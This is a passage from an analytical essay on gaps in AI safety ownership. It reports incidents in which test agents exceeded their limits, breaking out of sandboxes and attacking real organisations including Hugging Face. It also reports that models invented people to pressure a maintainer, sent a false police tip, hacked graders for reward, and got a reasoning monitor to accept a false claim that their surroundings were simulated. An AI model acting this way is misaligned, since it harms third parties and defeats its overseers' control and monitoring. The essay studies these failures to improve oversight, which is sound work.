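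The tests seem to have been useful. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 conversations in which a user showed signs of emotional reliance, choosing ones that models were likely to handle badly. The August version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 50 per cent of them, according to OpenAI's automated grading, and an updated version did so in 97 per cent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 750,000 people out of 500 million users, but a small A/B test would include very few of them.

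OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test than the versions they replaced. Early measurements on real users pointed to a possible decline for GPT-5.1 Instant and a clear improvement for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI released both models in November 2025 and said it was investigating further.

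Accepting the lower scores may well have been reasonable, since the declines were slight and GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August model. But even with a launch-blocking test, somebody has to decide how bad a result must be to block the launch, and OpenAI's addendum does not specify this for emotional reliance. By November, the staff deciding on the launch had the researchers' measurements, but they could still judge a worse score acceptable.

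OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over many messages. It tested giving ChatGPT short safety summaries as context and reports that ordinary conversations were about as good with them as without. The work so far covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Emotional reliance would be another obvious candidate because it develops gradually, but OpenAI doesn't mention it.

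### Grok and the instructions around it

Grok's best-known failures of 2025 came mainly from changes around the model rather than from its training. In February it briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

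Somebody changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's reply bot on the social network X then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed an existing review process, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full. The company promised to check prompt edits more strictly, publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

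The May episode was a breach of procedure rather than misalignment in the strict sense, because someone had instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI's obvious remedy was to control who could edit the prompt.

The July episode is a better example of deployment-time misalignment. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that gave Grok's bot its instructions and accidentally added a set of old ones. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Staff noticed the next morning and began removing instructions to find the cause. They switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. These times come from xAI's technical statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces.

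xAI blamed three of the old lines, which Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog. One encouraged Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of hatred, a bot following these instructions would tend to join in. But none of the lines asked it to praise Hitler, so this was misalignment, even though an ordinary software fault had set it off.

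According to the statement, xAI had tested the underlying model, then tested and red-teamed the complete bot, including its prompt. Those tests could not have caught the problem, because the code changed afterwards. The review process for prompt edits might not have caught it either, because nobody had edited the prompt directly.

xAI's explanation is probably incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that over the 4 July weekend the company had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The technical statement attributes the behaviour to the old instructions and does not mention this new one. Willison also noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the published history of Grok's prompts. Outsiders reading that history, as xAI had invited them to do in May, could not have seen the instruction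 that the company later blamed.

It is unclear whether anyone in a safety role had to check such changes. In July, members of both houses of Congress asked Musk what testing came before each update and what had happened to the checks promised in May (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI's technical statement mentions monitoring by "technical staff", which could mean the monitoring team from May or the engineers who maintained the bot.

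xAI's framework of August 2025 is not much clearer. In it the company undertakes to designate "risk owners", but it does not name them or list who owns what. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It includes tests for dishonesty and sycophancy, and it describes Grok's presence on X as a way to spot problems and respond quickly. It has no rule for reviewing or retesting Grok after a change to its prompt, although xAI had by then blamed three public failures on changes to Grok's instructions. This is a strange omission, because the framework itself lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards.

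The version of xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June 2026 also makes risk owners responsible for watching for critical incidents. It lists events that may lead to new tests, including a model update, a serious incident and an integration that materially increases risk. It does not mention prompt edits, but one might qualify if xAI thought it changed the basis for accepting a risk.

So prompt changes may have been a risk that no one at xAI was responsible for in 2025. That is weak evidence for the claim about research and engineering, because co-founder Jimmy Ba led both safety and research at the company until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

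Several former employees blame xAI's priorities. One claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. Devin Kim, who led research tooling for Grok, is suing xAI. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety findings to the company's leaders, and that Ba had tried to avoid safety testing required in the EU. No court had tested these allegations when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) described the case in June. If they are true, naming a reviewer for prompt changes would not have helped unless xAI's leaders had let that person delay a change.

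### When another company deploys the model

xAI at least wrote Grok's instructions on X itself. A company that builds a product on someone else's model writes its own system prompt, connects its own tools and chooses its own users, and the model's developer may see little of this. The developer might regard the product's safety as the customer's job, while the customer assumes that the developer has already dealt with it. The engineer who told Widder and Nafus that the client was ultimately responsible for a translation service was reasoning in this way.

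Some of a developer's protections may be lost when another company deploys its model. A commenter on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the 2025 framework, wondered whether companies that buy xAI's model could avoid Grok's problems by writing their own prompts. They might avoid its political outbursts, but xAI also uses a system prompt to tell its models not to deceive people, and a customer who replaced that prompt could lose the instruction without realising it. The 2026 framework invites downstream companies to report problems, but this will help only if someone at those companies is looking for them.

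Some security practitioners therefore argue that AI safety staff are too concentrated in laboratories. They reason much as systems safety engineers do. An agent with unnecessary permission to delete patient records is dangerous because a hospital granted the permission and nobody from a laboratory was there to object. In older industries, both the companies that make a product and the companies that use it employ safety staff. Airlines have their own safety managers, even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to manage the risks of the quantitative models they used, including models they had bought, and to have independent staff challenge those models. The EU's AI Act gives companies that deploy AI in high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, duties including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs.

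There is less evidence about how bad the shortage is. In 2025, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and the software company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 professionals. About 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, and roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They can write a policy, but many probably could not recognise a misaligned agent from its logs. Having a named person is only one of the conditions of owning a risk, and these companies may have named people who lack the necessary skill.

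A 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells customer-communication software, found that 74 per cent of companies running AI agents for customer communication had shut one down or rolled one back. Among companies with the most mature governance, the figure was 81 per cent. Better monitoring could explain the higher figure, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more problems to fix. But companies with mature governance may also run more agents and use them in riskier settings.

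People who want to spread safety staff more widely also claim that there are more qualified candidates than funded jobs, and point out that MATS Research accepts only about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants to its training programme. This is weak evidence, because rejected applicants may not be able to do the work. For small firms, cost is a more immediate obstacle. One proposal would require products that affect fewer than 1,000 people a week to have only a part-time owner with the power to halt them. It would require full-time staff above that level, and independent reviewers and auditors above a million people. These thresholds would be easy to apply, but they don't account for how badly each person could be hurt. For example, a tool that advises on doses for 900 patients may need more care than one that recommends films to 900,000 viewers.

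Laboratories would still have to do much of the safety work. Even advocates of moving safety staff out of the laboratories accept that protection against help with biological weapons has to come from the laboratory that developed the model, because if it were left to customers, a single careless one could undo it. A laboratory can also compare abuse across all its customers, study a model's internal workings and retrain it. If a hospital had built a service on a model as sycophantic as the April version of GPT-4o, its staff could have noticed the flattery and stopped using the model, but they could not have changed the training reward that caused it. They would have had to report the problem to the laboratory, and a fix would have depended on somebody there being responsible for acting on the report.

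## Gaps in the monitoring of tests, training and internal use

Users noticed within days when GPT-4o began to flatter them, and within hours when Grok began to praise Hitler. The public can't observe a model that is in training, under test or used only by its developer's staff, so the company depends on its own monitoring. A monitoring gap is a setting where a model acts but nobody reliably watches it, or where nobody who sees a problem can act on it.

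In 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards for these tests to find out the most it could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests these were, have each published accounts of what their staff noticed and when. These accounts are the most detailed evidence so far on the third premise, that some risks are covered by neither research nor engineering roles.

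### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own, ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

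OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. One agent needed a missing file and asked whoever read its note to upload it. Other agents found the notes and replied, and the server became an unofficial message board.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Training and testing continued, and OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did in response.

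On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which are open. OpenAI's incident responders traced the sweep to the test and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

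The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July their activity made it unavailable, and the responders returned after an alert on 5 July. This time they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

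Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they copied private code and collected passwords and keys. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

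Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents in other test runs were attacking the company's infrastructure. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

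On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI recognised the intrusion a week after it ended, partly by luck, because the alert that led to the discovery was about different attacks. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone on 19 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

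### The decisions of 27 June and 7 July

The responders of 27 June came close to meeting the five conditions for owning a risk. Watching the research network was part of their job, they received the alert, and they correctly established what the agents were doing. Their advice also had influence, since the run continued after they gave it. The episode is more like the GPT-4o launch, where the people deciding heard a warning and discounted it, than like a problem that nobody was assigned to.

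The responders may have lacked the skill to judge what they had found. A port sweep from a machine built for hacking practice can look like a test working as intended. An alignment researcher might have been more alarmed that agents in separate runs, which should not have known about one another, were cooperating. If so, the division of expertise did matter on 27 June. But OpenAI has not explained the reasoning behind the advice, and a researcher might have given the same advice.

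In July the responders treated the outage as a break-in to a server. They worked quickly and competently, but closing the holes in the server did not change the agents or their tasks. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. When testing resumed on 7 July, the agents had the same training and many of the same unsolved tasks, and the rebuilt server had flaws of its own.

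OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not grasp its significance. Responders had identified it eight days earlier. Communication failed within incident response, among people who did the same kind of work, so better relations between researchers and engineers would not obviously have prevented the failure.

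### Reasoning that OpenAI wasn't monitoring

Current models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model can read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning for some time, but it had watched the coding agents its own staff used more closely than research workloads, meaning training runs and tests, including those in which an unreleased model practised cyberattacks.

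The agents' reasoning would have been worth reading, because they wrote quite openly about deceiving the program that graded them. When OpenAI reviewed millions of past transcripts, it found that its models had learned during training to probe the computers around them, especially when a tool they expected was missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

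OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, although OpenAI built the system knowing what it needed to catch. It is less clear that the alert would have changed anything, because the security team had already received one two weeks before the breach and the test continued.

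OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. It does not define these categories, but the difficulty is probably that security staff normally look for outside intruders, while staff who handle safety incidents are used to models producing something harmful for a user. In this case, the intruder was the company's own model and there was no user. OpenAI believes that recognising the problem can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training.

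This diagnosis is the best support for the third premise in the OpenAI case, because it describes a risk that several groups could each reasonably have considered someone else's. But the groups differ more in subject than in whether they produce findings or running systems, since alignment and security both employ researchers and engineers. The diagnosis also comes from a company explaining why it is now rewriting its response rules. It is more comfortable for the company to conclude that this was a new kind of incident than that it made the wrong decision on 27 June, though both could be true.

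### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models.

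Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, and neither company knew. In one incident Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public registry removed it. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

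Someone should have confirmed before each test that the environment was actually sealed. This is one of the "interface responsibilities" that Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connection or read the logs more thoroughly. The gap was between the two organisations, although engineers at either one could have done the check in a few minutes.

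The first review also missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, staff found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

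Anthropic therefore already had the records, and it took about a day to find the first three incidents once it looked. Before July it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so staff reading a random 1 per cent of all runs would have had about a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those runs. Reading 10 per cent would have given them about an even chance.

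In April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, and Anthropic moved some 150 product engineers to it. Anthropic wrote in August that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by partners.

The omission makes sense if the aim was to protect the company. The effort limited access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters and tightened controls on the agents that staff used. The tests had fictional targets and ran on separate infrastructure that held nothing worth stealing. Anthropic has since concluded that a capable agent is a threat even in an environment like that. Someone who had started by asking where Claude was being instructed to attack things would probably have looked at the tests first.

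The gap remained even though researchers whom Anthropic had rotated out of model training joined the security engineers in this effort. Those researchers may have known little about misalignment, so safety researchers might still have caught the gap. Even so, the case is a warning that mixing professions doesn't automatically reveal what a project has left out.

For Claude's training, by contrast, Anthropic had made staff responsible for finding tasks that rewarded cheating, and they had automated tools to help. But by the spring of 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than these staff could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged cheating, broken instructions or other faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use. Reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

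### How research changed Anthropic's diagnosis

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, because its instructions implied that they were. In September the company withdrew this interpretation. When researchers replayed the episode in which Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, and gave the model clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

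Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught them reliably. But a newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

An engineer who relied on this monitor would have received no alert, and might not have known why. Finding the weakness took experiments on how Mythos 5 justifies itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour from their own experiments at AISI. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.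 People who build monitors need to know this, so it is important that researchers pass such findings on to engineers, even though a failure to do so did not cause the incidents.

### The UK institute's test of July 2026

In late July, AISI was comparing seven models on two simulated networks. Over 122 runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

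AISI and the developers shared the duties that might have prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI had built classifiers to block dangerous hacking, and AISI, as a trusted tester, switched them off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI also chose to allow internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. AISI had good reasons for both choices, since real attackers have internet access and the classifiers would hide what the model could do. Together, though, these choices left AISI's own monitoring as the main protection, and AISI had not built a way to monitor tests as they ran.

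AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run. The misbehaviour had started about three days before it was discovered, on 25 July, but the response was much faster than OpenAI's in June. Having separate jobs evidently did not slow the staff down. Security staff noticed the traffic, the people who understood the test explained it, and somebody had the authority to stop the test.

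AISI's staff had a large advantage over the responders at OpenAI because they already knew about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had made public a week earlier. That made strange traffic during a hacking test harder to dismiss. Even so, AISI had not blocked internet access before the misbehaviour began.

AISI also reported on 21 July that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, and on 23 July it published a report on testing AI companies' internal monitors for weaknesses. So some of its researchers were studying how other organisations' monitors failed while its own testers had no purpose-built monitor. That looks like a failure to pass research findings on to the people running the tests. The evidence for this is weaker because AISI had only a few days to redesign the test, and because cheating is very different from inventing people to deceive a stranger. AISI's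 earlier work on containment dealt mostly with models that break out of a sandbox, which no agent did here.

A warning from Anthropic might have helped more. By 24 July the company knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking test, and it had stopped its own tests. In its July account, Anthropic says it told Irregular and the three victims on 27 July. It does not mention telling other testers, although it may have contacted some privately. The AISI agents, most of which ran on Mythos 5, were active from 25 to 28 July.

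Afterwards, AISI searched its past transcripts for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that these contained close to four million messages. AISI (2026) has since taken the position that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. On this view, understanding misalignment is valuable, but a test's safety should not depend on it.

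### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, in an incident that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October and that did not involve hacking skills. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the murder. The model used the form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the site gave no description of the killer. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on to investigators.

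The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

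Internet access was deliberate in this case, since the task was to use live websites. In September Anthropic had reported that its search of 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious as the four break-ins. The false tip is consistent with that, because it did much less damage. But people searching for cyberattacks will probably not treat a paragraph typed into a web form as an emergency. As of October, after two months of improvements to its monitoring, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

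### A gap between environments

The four sets of cybersecurity incidents came to light in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff recognised it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alert about separate attacks on OpenAI's network |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
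| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |

No one assigned to watch the test made the discovery in any of these cases. One explanation is that the companies protected their products but neglected their research environments. If so, the staff's professions had little to do with the gaps in monitoring.

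OpenAI tried its production safeguards on transcripts from the incident and found that they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In early experiments, the instructions and software that surround its coding product cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the original rate. At Anthropic, the classifiers on the publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Both companies already had these protections running for customers.

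The monitoring of internal use supports the same explanation. Both companies already monitored the coding agents their staff used, although Anthropic extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents only after the incidents. Researchers and engineers had separate jobs at these companies whether a model was serving customers, helping staff write code or taking a test. If the separation alone caused neglect, the monitoring should have been about equally poor in all these settings, but it was much worse for tests.

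The objection is that the monitoring gap between environments could reflect the division between professions, since researchers mostly run the experiments and engineers mostly run the products. A customer-facing service comes with people on call and a budget for monitoring, while researchers want an environment that restricts them as little as possible. OpenAI describes its controls on the research environment as a balance between security and usefulness.

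That objection is weaker because engineers were present in OpenAI's research environment. They had a working security tool and investigated on 27 June. The difference between environments explains well why nobody was reading the models' reasoning during tests, but not why people who had discovered the message board let the test continue.

Staffing doesn't explain all of the difference. Testers have good reason to turn off blocking when they need to measure what a model can do, but they can still have a monitor watch the run and alert a person. Even this kind of monitoring needs more care during training, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor reacts may learn to hide its behavior from it. Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for training partly to avoid this.

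### Did staff simply underestimate the models?

Another explanation is that everyone was surprised. People who think a model cannot do much damage will not spend much on monitoring it. OpenAI designed its controls for the threat as it understood it at the time. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

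The organisations' behaviour after 21 July supports this explanation. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, and AISI ended its runs within an hour. Neither had reorganised its teams by then, but their staff now knew that a model under test could attack a real company. OpenAI's staff were also slower to act on 27 June than on 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running.

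Surprise explains the restart of 7 July less well, because OpenAI's responders already knew that agents had taken over a server when the tests resumed two days later. Perhaps they thought that the agents had exploited one unusual flaw and would not find another. If so, they seriously underestimated how persistently these agents would keep trying. Researchers who had read the training transcripts could have corrected that specific mistake, since the transcripts showed models learning to persist.

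Underestimating the models and dividing the work can therefore both contribute to the same failure, if the people who made the decision were too optimistic and colleagues elsewhere had reason to know better. This doesn't seem to have happened in Anthropic's tests with Irregular, where nobody at either company knew that the internet connection was open. It may have happened at AISI, although the relevant findings were only days old.

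Whether the OpenAI case fits the third premise depends on which team saw the message board in May. If its members were researchers who never told the incident responders, or who told them and got no answer, the case would fit closely. If they were infrastructure staff who reported it to their own managers, the failure would have been in judgement or communication within engineering. OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led to a faster response. But it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini points out, so no outsider has yet reported on how OpenAI handled that first observation.

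## Whether the division of labour or something else explains neglect

The fourth premise is that the division between research and engineering causes some risks to be neglected. The organisations behind the 2026 incidents divided their safety work, but they also had deadlines, staff with strong views about which risks matter, risks that were hard to measure, and limits on who could see how people used their models. Any of these could cause a risk to be neglected. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to measure which risks get attention, and a prediction that follows from only one explanation.

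### Counting papers on high-risk areas

The best count so far is of research papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. These came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team found most of them in OpenAlex, an open database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

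A search for words such as "safety", "privacy" and "evaluation" removed about half of the papers. A language model then checked the titles and abstracts of the rest and rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. About one in six of the company papers and one in eight of the university papers concerned safety or reliability.

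The team ran a separate keyword search for papers on eight areas it considered high-risk and found 67 from companies and 217 from universities. The table gives each area's share of all the generative AI papers from companies and, separately, from universities. The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers matched two areas.

| Area | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
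|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behaviour: sycophancy, persuasion, addiction, reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
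| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| All areas | 67 | 4.4% | 217 | 6.1% |

The behaviour row is the closest to deployment-time misalignment, and companies and universities have almost the same share in it, which is evidence against the fourth premise. Universities don't run chatbots for millions of customers, so their researchers have no in-house safety engineers to be separated from. If that separation were the main reason for the shortage of papers, universities should have a much larger share than companies. Someone who believes the premise could reply that universities are on the research side of a larger division, in which companies do all the engineering. But reorganising teams inside a laboratory would not change that larger division.

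### What papers leave out

The 4.4 per cent is a share of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. Even if every company safety paper had been about these eight areas, they would have made up only about 17 per cent of all generative AI papers. The keywords are also crude. The word "financial" would pick up a paper on forecasting share prices, and a paper on models that sabotage their supervisors might match none of the keywords. The team's breakdown implies that only about 40 per cent of the papers in the eight areas counted as safety research.

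A more serious problem is that safeguards engineers publish little. Strauss and colleagues found just four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, two of them about Google's advertisements. Yet Anthropic alone runs classifiers over trillions of tokens, so companies clearly paid a lot of attention to filtering. The count also excludes system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI published its emotional reliance results for GPT-5.1 in a system card.

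Companies may also choose not to publish their research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons: a paper on defences could help attackers, a useful method could help competitors, and writing papers takes time. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps for competitive reasons.

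These omissions bias the count toward finding neglect, which is the bias that matters most here. If a company's researchers wrote about future models while its engineers handled every risk of the current one well, a count of its papers would make it look as though the company neglected live use. Publication counts are therefore decent evidence about what researchers attend to, but poor evidence about what a whole company attends to.

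### Other counts, older and newer

Researchers paid little attention to real use even before most companies sold chatbots. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety research. They found 2,666 papers through a database search and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

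They sorted the papers by type of risk, and a paper could count under more than one. The largest group, with 110 papers, dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual inputs that make a system fail. Another 72 dealt with a lack of monitoring, though this mostly meant difficulty in understanding how a model works. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, had 20 papers, including those on existential risk. Of the methods used, 115 papers developed algorithms and tested them on data, 86 used simulated agents, and only seven tested anything in the real world.

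The figure of seven is probably too low. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that applied to only one domain, which include much of the real-world testing, and much company research never goes through peer review.

A newer count, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, used data to the end of 2023 and found that safety research was growing fast but was still a very small part of AI research. At the three main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

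The topics have also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining them rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent. *Whose Safety?* links the change to the spread of chat models, so researchers seem to have shifted their attention as the products changed. It also notes that the shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, but a change this large is unlikely to be noise.

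Public statements by companies are another measure, one that doesn't depend on who writes papers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. Companies in the roles that 272 experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

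That result does not necessarily count against the second premise, that organisations act on risks that are somebody's job, because an outside expert's opinion that a company should deal with misalignment does not give anyone in the company the task. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither had listed its shares.

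### What each explanation predicts

All the explanations predict that some risks will get too little attention, but they differ in which risks those are and what would help.

| Explanation | Risks it expects to find neglected | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Those that need a researcher's knowledge and an engineer's access | One team with both, on the same budget and schedule |
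| Commercial pressure | Those that are expensive to fix and that customers don't notice, especially before a launch | More time or money, or legal penalties |
| Belief that future catastrophe matters most | Limited harms that are already happening | Staff with different priorities |
| Ease of measurement | Those with no cheap, repeatable test | A good test |
| Access to usage data | Those that show up only in real use | Sharing the data, even if nobody changes jobs |

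### Pressure to ship

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the neglect to commercial incentives. A company that studied whether its chatbot was addictive might produce evidence for lawsuits against it. Their figures fit this explanation fairly well. Company papers were twice as likely as university papers to be about accuracy, which paying customers care about, and about a third as likely to be about misinformation, which mostly harms other people.

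Delaney and colleagues grouped 80 safety papers by topic, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. To examine the companies' incentives, they asked how far each kind of research helped a company's reputation, satisfied regulators or made its products more useful. The largest group, 31 papers, was about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. No papers were about harm from interactions between several AI systems or about controlling models that might be misaligned.

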